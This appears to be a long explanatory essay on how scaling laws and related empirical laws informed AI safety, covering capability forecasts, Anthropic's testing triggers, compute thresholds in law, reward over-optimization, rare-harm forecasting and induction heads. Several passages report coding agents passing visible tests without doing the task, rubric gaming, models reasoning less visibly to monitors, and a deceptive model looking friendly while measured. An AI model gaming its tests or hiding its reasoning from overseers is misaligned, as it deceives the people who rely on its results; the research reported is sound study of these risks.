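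They also thought that people may not discover a model's ability until they happen to ask for it. To illustrate this, they had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they oppose. The largest model had not been trained for this task, but it was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm designed for the purpose. It also showed similar racial bias.

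They argue that predictable loss speeds up development by making large models a safer investment, while what remains unpredictable makes deployment risky. This is somewhat uncomfortable for anyone who sees prediction as a safety tool. On this account, scaling laws changed what companies built well before they helped anyone build it safely.

Later in 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al.) collected many examples of abilities that were absent in small models and present in large ones. In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al.) responded that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the models. As a rough illustration, suppose that an addition problem has a four-digit answer and that a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p⁴. Scores of 1%, 8% and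 80% correspond to values of p of about 32%, 53% and 95%, which rise much more steadily. Giving credit for each correct digit would have revealed this improvement before the model could reliably get whole answers right.

This is a good objection to the claim that abilities appear suddenly, but it doesn't help as much with forecasting danger. A twenty-step cyberattack fails if only nineteen steps succeed, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A forecaster would need to identify the right components in advance, measure them on small models and know how they combine.

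Even scores on ordinary exam questions are hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem, for multiple-choice tests, to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. If a model assigns 30% to the correct option, it gets the question right when no other option has more than 20%, but wrong when one has 40%. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases. Predicting the score therefore requires knowing how the probabilities of a few specific wrong options will change with scale, which the loss curve does not show.

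### Forecasts in the GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast. Shortly after training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code. It used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's programming ability from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It forecast how often GPT-4 would pass the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic checks. The average of −ln(pass rate) fell approximately as a power law as compute increased, so the team could extrapolate it to GPT-4. The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

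OpenAI excluded the hardest problems because nobody can estimate a small model's pass rate on a problem it never solves. The method therefore applies only to tasks that small models can already do occasionally, and it cannot predict a dangerous ability that they lack entirely. OpenAI also reported a task on which performance had been getting worse with scale until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI wrote that accurate prediction of future capabilities "is important for safety" and that it hoped registering forecasts before large training runs would become common. But the main reason it gave for making training predictable was that tuning such large models by trial and error is impractical. In its discussion of predictable scaling, OpenAI did not mention any safety decision that depended on the forecast.

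### Effective compute as a trigger for testing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) voluntarily committed the company to pausing training or delaying release if a model became dangerous before suitable safeguards were ready. The company worried that a model might pass a dangerous level between tests, so it promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during a training run, as well as every three months. It also aimed to set its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level.

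Calculating effective compute requires a scaling law, which describes how loss falls as compute rises. Suppose better methods let a company reach a certain loss with compute C, and its old methods would have needed 4C. The new model then counts as having 4C of effective compute. By Kaplan's formula, a fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 7%.

The protocol links to the papers by Kaplan's and Ganguli's teams. Because it set out when Anthropic would stop and test, these links are rare evidence that the research influenced a company's decisions. But the scaling law supplied only the unit of measurement. Anthropic did not derive the factors of four and six from it, and gave the danger of overshooting as its reason for testing so often.

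Later versions relied on the law less and less. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions of the right buffer size. It kept the fourfold trigger, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) applied it to automated tests in risky domains, whereas the original had given test-set loss as its example. The 2025 version also called for full testing after six months of improvements from further training and other methods. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

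The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no effective-compute trigger. Instead, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The policy still uses prediction, since one threshold for stronger safeguards is an observed or expected doubling in the rate of AI progress, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the change.

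### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators adopted a simpler version of the idea. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act treats training compute as one approximation of what a model can do, and allows the Commission to change the number. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model simply as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither statute cites a particular scaling law as the reason for its threshold.

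The influence is therefore indirect at most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research organization, describes company frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for both laws. Legislators may have picked up the general belief that more compute means more ability, but they would not have needed a fitted exponent for that. Compute is also practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

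The scaling-law formulas do not single out 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁵ operations would train a model of about 290 billion parameters, and the corrected Hoffmann formula predicts a loss of 1.91. At 10²⁶ operations, the model would have about 910 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.88. Both predictions lie far outside the range of the original data, but the curve is smooth throughout and does not show at what point a model becomes dangerous.

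The loss a developer can reach with a given amount of compute also depends on how the developer splits it between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. They also noted that a smaller model takes less compute to run, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer than that ratio suggests. Such a model can cross a legal threshold while having a higher loss than a larger model trained with the same compute.

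### Whether prediction held up

In 2023 it was fairly reasonable to judge a model by its pretraining. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from that stage and that later training on human feedback did not significantly affect them. This changed in late 2024, when companies began to release models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. These models could solve problems that earlier ones could not, and they often did better still with more computation per question. The loss at the end of pretraining measures neither improvement. Two models with the same pretraining compute can now differ greatly in ability, and a single model's ability depends partly on how much computation it uses to answer.

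Forecasts of AI abilities did badly in this period. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with a strong record at forecasting in general, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he still predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

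Scaling laws predict loss, but the forecasters were predicting abilities and events in the world, so these misses do not refute the laws. They do show how little the laws help in forecasting them. Outsiders also can't easily check whether the loss curves still hold for the largest models, because companies keep the relevant figures private, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's size and compute.

In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. A scaling law relates loss to compute for a given set of methods, so it does not predict how quickly researchers, or their AI systems, will find better ones.

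Testing at fixed time intervals is less protective when progress speeds up. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which effective compute grows ninefold, so that a year at double the rate would bring 81-fold growth. Six months would then bring a threefold increase at the baseline rate, within the 2023 policy's fourfold limit, but a ninefold increase at the doubled rate. The extra analyses for new releases narrow this gap, but the case for measuring progress directly is stronger than when Anthropic gave up its trigger. In November 2026, the company announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models and said it had not yet observed such an effect from current ones. Part of a safety policy thus took effect because of a forecast, though the forecast was about the pace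 of research and did not come from a curve relating loss to compute.

### Theory or curve fitting

From 2023 to 2025, scaling laws affected safety decisions at least at Anthropic, which used effective compute to determine when it had to test its models. This may not have made much difference, because the company could have used raw compute or the calendar instead, and it relied partly on the calendar from the beginning. The general idea of predictable scaling also predates Kaplan's paper. Ganguli and colleagues trace it to earlier work on machine translation and speech recognition. The fitted law added a way to measure better methods and more compute on one scale.

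The people who trained the models and fitted the curves deserve most of the credit for these predictions. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws and Boyle's law. Long before Newton explained Kepler's laws, astronomers could use them to predict where a planet would be, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss without an accepted explanation of the scaling exponent. The quantization model came later, and Anthropic's method of converting loss into effective compute would work equally well if that model were false.

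Theory did make one modest contribution, which was the form of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. They took it from a standard decomposition in statistical learning theory, which splits a model's error into an unavoidable part, a part due to the limits of the model and a part due to finite training. The decomposition determined which terms to include, but they had to measure all five constants.

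## Scaling laws for misbehaviour

A loss curve is a poor guide to danger, so some researchers have tried to fit curves to misbehaviour itself. Examples include how training on an imperfect reward goes wrong and how often a model gives a rare harmful answer.

### Inverse scaling

The simplest approach is to test models of increasing size and see whether a fault gets worse. In 2022 the organizers of the Inverse Scaling Prize asked for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, and they chose eleven. In one of them, the model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was sensible. Larger models were more likely to judge the decision by the bet's outcome and ignore the odds. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them.

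Many of these trends did not last. In late 2022, a team at Google tested larger models on the eleven tasks and found that performance on only four still got steadily worse with size, while performance on six got worse and then recovered. GPT-4 later got the betting questions right. OpenAI mentioned this reversal in its report on the model but did not say that the reversal had affected any decision.

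OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes a newer trend in which models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing down their steps. This makes them harder to monitor, and OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases.

### Reward over-optimization

In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want. Goodhart's law is an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens to reward models as optimization against them continues.

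The experiment needed more human judgments than the team could afford, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team used most of these labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights instead.

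With either method, the true reward rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". With 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. Results on single questions are noisy, and the pattern becomes regular only when averaged over many.

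To measure the amount of optimization, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the one they started from. This is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier it is to give that answer than the original was. A KL of 4 corresponds to a typical factor of e⁴, or about 55. For best-of-n sampling there is an exact formula:

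KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d = √KL, the average true reward R, counted from zero at the start, closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. For best-of-n sampling, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). For example, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2.

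| Samples (n) | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer who drew 60,000 samples would gain a third less than one who drew 147. A proxy with half the β would double the best achievable reward, but reaching it would take about 24 million samples.

The same calculation for reinforcement learning puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). This peak is harder to predict because α/β is in the exponent. If α/β is 3 and a developer estimates 3.3, the predicted stopping point overshoots the peak by 35% in d and 82% in KL.

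These laws are empirical and were chosen because they fit the data. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still held at n = 60,000, which makes it a prediction rather than what Chan calls retrodiction. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models were more resistant to over-optimization. A larger language model did not over-optimize more, since performance peaked at almost the same KL for models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

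A short piece of theory helps to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score x, the average true reward is

x · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises by half a point for each point the proxy rises. In the experiments the true reward fell, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

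The biggest limitation is that the experiment uses a gold model in place of human raters, so it leaves out their errors. Human raters can prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues also warn that the law may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate their reward model, which theirs could not do.

The paper reports no case in which a developer used the law to decide how long to train or how large a reward model to build. Under simplifying assumptions, its formula predicts that k rounds of collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the reward model during training add βd log k to the final reward. Developers were already doing this, and they were already penalizing KL divergence to keep models close to their starting point. In the paper's experiment, the penalty did no more than stopping early would have, although the team suspected that this result was sensitive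 to the experiment's settings.

### Direct preference training and reasoning models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization still occurs, even though there is no separate proxy to exploit. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 judge the results. Quality again rose and then fell as KL grew. Models with a loose limit on KL were often at their best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The evidence for the rise and fall therefore seems stronger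 than the evidence for either formula.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve. The best of n such draws is typically about σ√(2 log n) above average, where σ is the spread. Since best-of-n sampling has a KL of roughly log n, the gain grows like √KL. But nobody can pick the best answer without enough comparisons to identify it, so M comparisons set a second ceiling:

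gain ∝ √min(log M, KL)

The theorem covers only the simplified model, but the formula also closely fitted experiments with real reward models. It implies that preference data has steeply diminishing returns, since going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the data ceiling by only about 22%. It also suggests that a developer should let the KL limit grow with log M. Aouad and colleagues call using some such limit the consensus recipe, though the practice predates their rule for setting it. The formula levels off at the ceiling and does not by itself produce the fall that Gao's team saw. In some runs in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the proxy was so poor that the true reward fell from the first few extra samples, much earlier than expected.

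For reasoning models and coding agents, the proxy is often a set of automatic tests, and a model hacks the reward when it passes them without doing the task. The evidence on how scale affects this is mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on hidden ones. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, and the gap was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. But in the training environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only above a certain model size. A forecast based on only one of these results could easily get the direction of the trend wrong.

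Better grading does not necessarily help either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained against a written scoring guide, or rubric. Strong AI judges preferred the trained model's answers when they applied the rubric, but the original model's answers when they compared the two without it. The judges had applied the rubric correctly, but it rewarded completeness more than it penalized padding and factual drift.

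### Forecasting rare harmful answers

A company may test a model on a few thousand questions and then release it to users who send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to show up in the test.

Their method uses the fact that a question which fails to elicit a harmful answer once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Each question has some probability p of producing the harmful answer, and this can be measured even when it is tiny. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood, describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Jones and colleagues define a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assume that, among the riskiest questions, it follows a straight line:

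log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one question in n exceeds. The method fits a and b to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extends the line. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p by the same fraction.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the riskiest question in a hundred gets a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the riskiest in a thousand once in 10,000. The tenfold increase in questions has multiplied −log₁₀ p by two thirds, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases would take it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the riskiest question in 100,000 should get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. A test of a thousand questions, each asked once, would probably have found no harmful answers.

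The team tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by a factor of thousands. Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

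They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all users. This chance can be high even if no single question is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 questions has a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The forecasts assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. This assumption is weakest for the most dangerous users, those trying to break a model, because they change their questions when one fails. Jones and colleagues also tested the method only up to a few hundred thousand questions, since checking it at a billion would be too expensive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) develops more efficient estimates of each question's risk and uses them in similar forecasts.

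This is the most practical of the laws for misbehaviour, and its stated purpose is to inform release decisions. Several of the paper's authors worked at Anthropic, including Jared Kaplan, known for the loss scaling laws, but the paper does not name a release that depended on such a forecast. Its theory also comes from statistics rather than deep learning. It treats the trained model as a black box that produces answers with certain probabilities, so it would work equally well if the model were not a neural network.

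### Consistent and inconsistent errors

By 2025, several groups had found a new form of inverse scaling, in which letting a model reason for longer made its answers worse. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of errors these longer attempts contain. A model that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. One that is merely confused should fail differently on each attempt. They split the error accordingly:

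error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Several reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, answered each question at least 30 times, on science exams, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors were less consistent where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but slightly less consistent ones on the hardest, though this second trend was noisy. In an artificial task, small networks learned to imitate a program that minimises a simple mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance,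 so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the coherent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Critics on the forum LessWrong thought this conclusion went much too far. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM argues that the abstract emphasized the few experiments in which larger models were less coherent, and that the paper's measure of incoherence is a poor guide to danger because it is only a ratio. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias counts as highly incoherent, although it almost never fails.

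A simple case supports him. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model gives the wrong one with probability q. Under squared error, bias² is 2q² and variance is 2q(1 − q), so incoherence is 1 − q. On a question like this, incoherence rises simply because the model improves, from 0.6 when it is wrong 40% of the time to 0.99 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that the measure was meant to describe the failures that remain, however rare they are. He expects measured trends in the types of error to predict superhuman systems better than thought experiments do. He also said that a deceptive model would appear in the data as bias, since it would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM, replying to a different commenter, wrote that a deceptive model could look incoherent but friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. The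 team accepted part of the criticism and revised the blog post to make clear that incoherence refers only to the makeup of the errors. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the post's sloppiness.

The finding about longer reasoning is more robust, but its cause is disputed. Harder questions take longer, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions may explain this, because a long chain of plausible reasoning can end at more of the available answers than a short one can, whichever model produces it.

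The more serious gap for alignment, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that their tasks had clear correct answers and they saw no meaningful difference between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Where the two differ, they expect bias to dominate as models improve, because a capable model will reliably do what its training rewarded. Gao's team studied this situation, and *The Hot Mess of AI* recommends giving reward hacking more weight in research because of it. The paper does not report that any developer has trained or released a model differently because of this recommendation.

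## Induction heads and the sudden onset of in-context learning

The scaling laws discussed so far describe a network without examining its internals. Induction heads are probably the best-known case in which researchers worked out how a part of a language model operates and linked its appearance during training to an abrupt gain in ability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, argued for this link and presented the work partly as a contribution to safety.

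In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in its input to predict later text better, with no change to its weights. For example, given ten English words, each followed by its French translation, a good model will translate an eleventh. The term also covers simpler cases, such as predicting a character's surname better once it has appeared in the text.

### The two-head circuit

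These language models are transformers, which hold a list of numbers for each token in the input and update it layer by layer. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between positions. At each position, the head computes a query and compares it with a key computed at each earlier position. Where the two match well, the head copies information from the earlier position to the current one.

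An induction circuit uses two heads in different layers. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) traces the circuit on the sequence a b c a b, which should continue with c. The first head, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and records the token there.

| Position | Token | Record from the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | none |
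| 2 | b | preceded by a |
| 3 | c | preceded by b |
| 4 | a | preceded by c |
| 5 | b | preceded by a |

The second head is the induction head. At position 5 the current token is b, so the head's query matches the record "preceded by b", which only position 3 has. The head attends to position 3 and copies the token there, c, raising its probability as the next token.

The induction circuit needs two layers because a head's attention depends only on what the two positions contain. In the sequence "a b c ... b", the second b should attend to c, but position 3 contains no sign that b came before c unless a head in an earlier layer has copied that information there. The circuit works regardless of what the tokens mean, so researchers can find induction heads by giving a model a random sequence twice and checking which heads attend from each token in the second copy to the token that followed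 it in the first.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested this account in small two-layer models, in a replication published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealized ones. For the previous-token head, the idealized pattern recovered 99% of the performance lost by disabling it. For the induction head, a simple pattern recovered about 65%, and about 75% once it could also match two tokens in a row. The explanation of the induction head is therefore good but incomplete, even in a very small model.

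### The evidence from 34 models

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, from a one-layer model to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They saved copies of each during training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they disabled a single attention head. To measure in-context learning, they compared a model's average loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. A model that uses context well should have a lower loss on the 500th token.

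In the models with more than one layer, the gap between these losses grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5. The change happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or between 1 and 3 billion in the small models. Induction heads formed during the same period. The training loss also showed a visible bump, which is unusual because the loss averages over so many tokens that most new abilities don't visibly change it.

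The models' predictions changed in the way an induction head would change them. After the transition, a model tested on the opening of a Harry Potter novel was better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared in the text. It was worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

This is still a correlation, and the heads and the ability might have a common cause. An induction circuit requires one layer to build on the output of another, and a network that has just learned to do this could acquire other mechanisms at the same time. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key for token j with the key for the token before it:

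k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. The blended key contains information about the preceding token, so a single layer can form an induction head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models never acquired, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

Disabling heads gave the strongest evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Ordinary transformers also contain MLP layers, which process each position separately. There the test is harder to interpret, because disabling a head can disrupt an MLP layer that depends on it. The team did not run the test on its large models, where it would have been expensive, and it had only about 15 saved copies of each to show when things changed. It graded its own evidence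 accordingly:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The team also gave examples of induction heads in large models doing more than literal copying. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, one head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the word in the earlier versions whose translation should come next. Another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines that fitted the same template, such as a month followed by an animal. These heads may run a looser version of the circuit that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones. But a few examples aren't enough to establish how much of a large model's in-context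 learning works this way, and most of the later dispute is about that question, the bottom right cell of the table.

### Function vector heads

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues deliberately chose the broader measure. In 2023 other researchers found a different set of heads that seemed important for few-shot learning.

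These heads produce a function vector, a list of numbers that represents the task. To find these heads, researchers give a model many prompts for one task, such as naming antonyms, and average each head's output. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task, and insert one head's average output. The head's score is how much this raises the probability of the correct answer. Adding the vector can make a model produce antonyms even when the prompt has no examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that only some of the heads involved behave like induction heads on repeated random text.

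*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Few heads were in the top 2% for both induction and function vector scores, but the function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Disabling a model's strongest induction heads can therefore disable some function vector heads too, which would make induction look more important than it is.

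To separate the effects, they disabled induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, few-shot accuracy fell about as little as when they disabled random heads. Disabling function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads lowered accuracy a lot, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. But on the measure from 2022, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to. The induction circuit is real and helps models predict later tokens, but it does not account for most few-shot learning in larger models.

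The choice of measure also affects how sudden the onset looks. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and then strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads formed, but kept rising gradually afterward.

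Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that went the other way. They speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function vector mechanism. Blocking induction heads during training would test whether function vector heads still form without them, but they leave that experiment to future work. Function vector heads may also need to be divided into two groups. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that, in three Pythia models, some of these heads support the demonstrated task while others suppress it, so disabling them all together measures only their net effect.

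### Predicting when the heads form

A demanding test of how well researchers understand a mechanism is to predict when it will form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, come fairly close with an empirical law. The number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form is about

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

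where B is the batch size, counted in text sequences, and C is the context length, the number of tokens in each sequence. For B = 512 and C = 1,024, the three factors are about 574,000, 50.9 and 13.9, so N is about 0.4 billion tokens. Each step covers 512 × 1,024 tokens, so the heads should start to form after roughly 780 steps. Doubling the batch size would delay the onset by 55% in tokens but bring it forward by 23% in steps. Larger batches make each step more useful, but with diminishing returns.

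The formula does not include model size, which had no significant effect in the 35 models used for the fit, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Their predicted and observed onsets had a correlation of 0.986. This is impressive for a formula that uses only settings chosen before training, but its constants come from runs in which the onset was already known.

The small models from 2022 provide a rough independent check of the formula. They used a context length of 8,192 and about a million tokens per step, which implies a batch size of around 128. For these values, the formula gives 0.37 billion tokens, well below the 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues reported. Some of the difference may come from how onset is defined, because Aoyama and colleagues date it to the first bend in the curve, while the 2022 window covers the period of rapid change. The context length was also four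 times the longest in the fit, and the training data were different. The formula is probably best used only for training runs similar to those it was fitted to.

Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often tokens repeated and how often a repeated token had the same successor as before. When repeats were common but the successor was the same only 10% of the time, induction heads never formed. They did form when repeats were much rarer but the successor was the same 90% of the time, even though the number of repeated token pairs was equal in both cases. Models therefore seem to learn to copy only when copying is likely to predict the next token correctly.

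### What became of the safety claims

Olsson and colleagues gave three reasons why their findings might matter for safety. The first was that if an ability can appear abruptly during training, dangerous behavior might too, leaving developers little time to prepare. They cited earlier work in which reward hacking emerged abruptly.

Later research makes the induction transition seem a weaker analogy for this danger. Few-shot accuracy, which is closer to the abilities that worry people, rose gradually. A model's attention patterns also don't all form at once. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed models of about a billion parameters and compared induction heads with attention sinks, which are heads that put much of their attention on the first token. In models trained on one large web dataset, the number of training tokens needed for each to form differed by a factor of 10 to 20,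 and one developed gradually while the other appeared abruptly.

The onset formula shows that an abrupt change can be predictable. But researchers could find the formula only because they already knew the mechanism, had a simple test for it and could watch it form in dozens of training runs that needed little compute. They have none of these advantages with a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, notes that nearly all the evidence for early warning from internal changes is retrospective. Researchers find the mechanism in a finished model and then look for signs of it in copies saved earlier in training.

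The second claim was about mesa-optimization, the safety researchers' term for their worry that training might produce a model that itself runs an optimization process, perhaps with a goal its developers did not intend. In-context learning could plausibly involve such a process, because the model adapts to new information without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of mesa-optimization and pointed out that, at least in small models, the main mechanism of in-context learning was the much simpler induction head.

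A year later, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, did find a form of it. They trained transformers to predict sequences of numerical states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, generated by artificial systems. One way to make such predictions is to fit a table of numbers Φ that turns each state into a guess at the next, by reducing the squared error on the sequence so far:

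L(Φ) = Σ ½‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

If Φ starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives this prediction for the state after sₜ:

η Σ sᵢ₊₁(sᵢ · sₜ)

The sum runs over the earlier states, and a simplified attention layer can compute it exactly by comparing the current state with each earlier one and copying the state that followed it in proportion to the match. Von Oswald and colleagues found evidence that trained transformers do something similar over several layers. As in the induction circuit, an early layer joins each state to the one before it.

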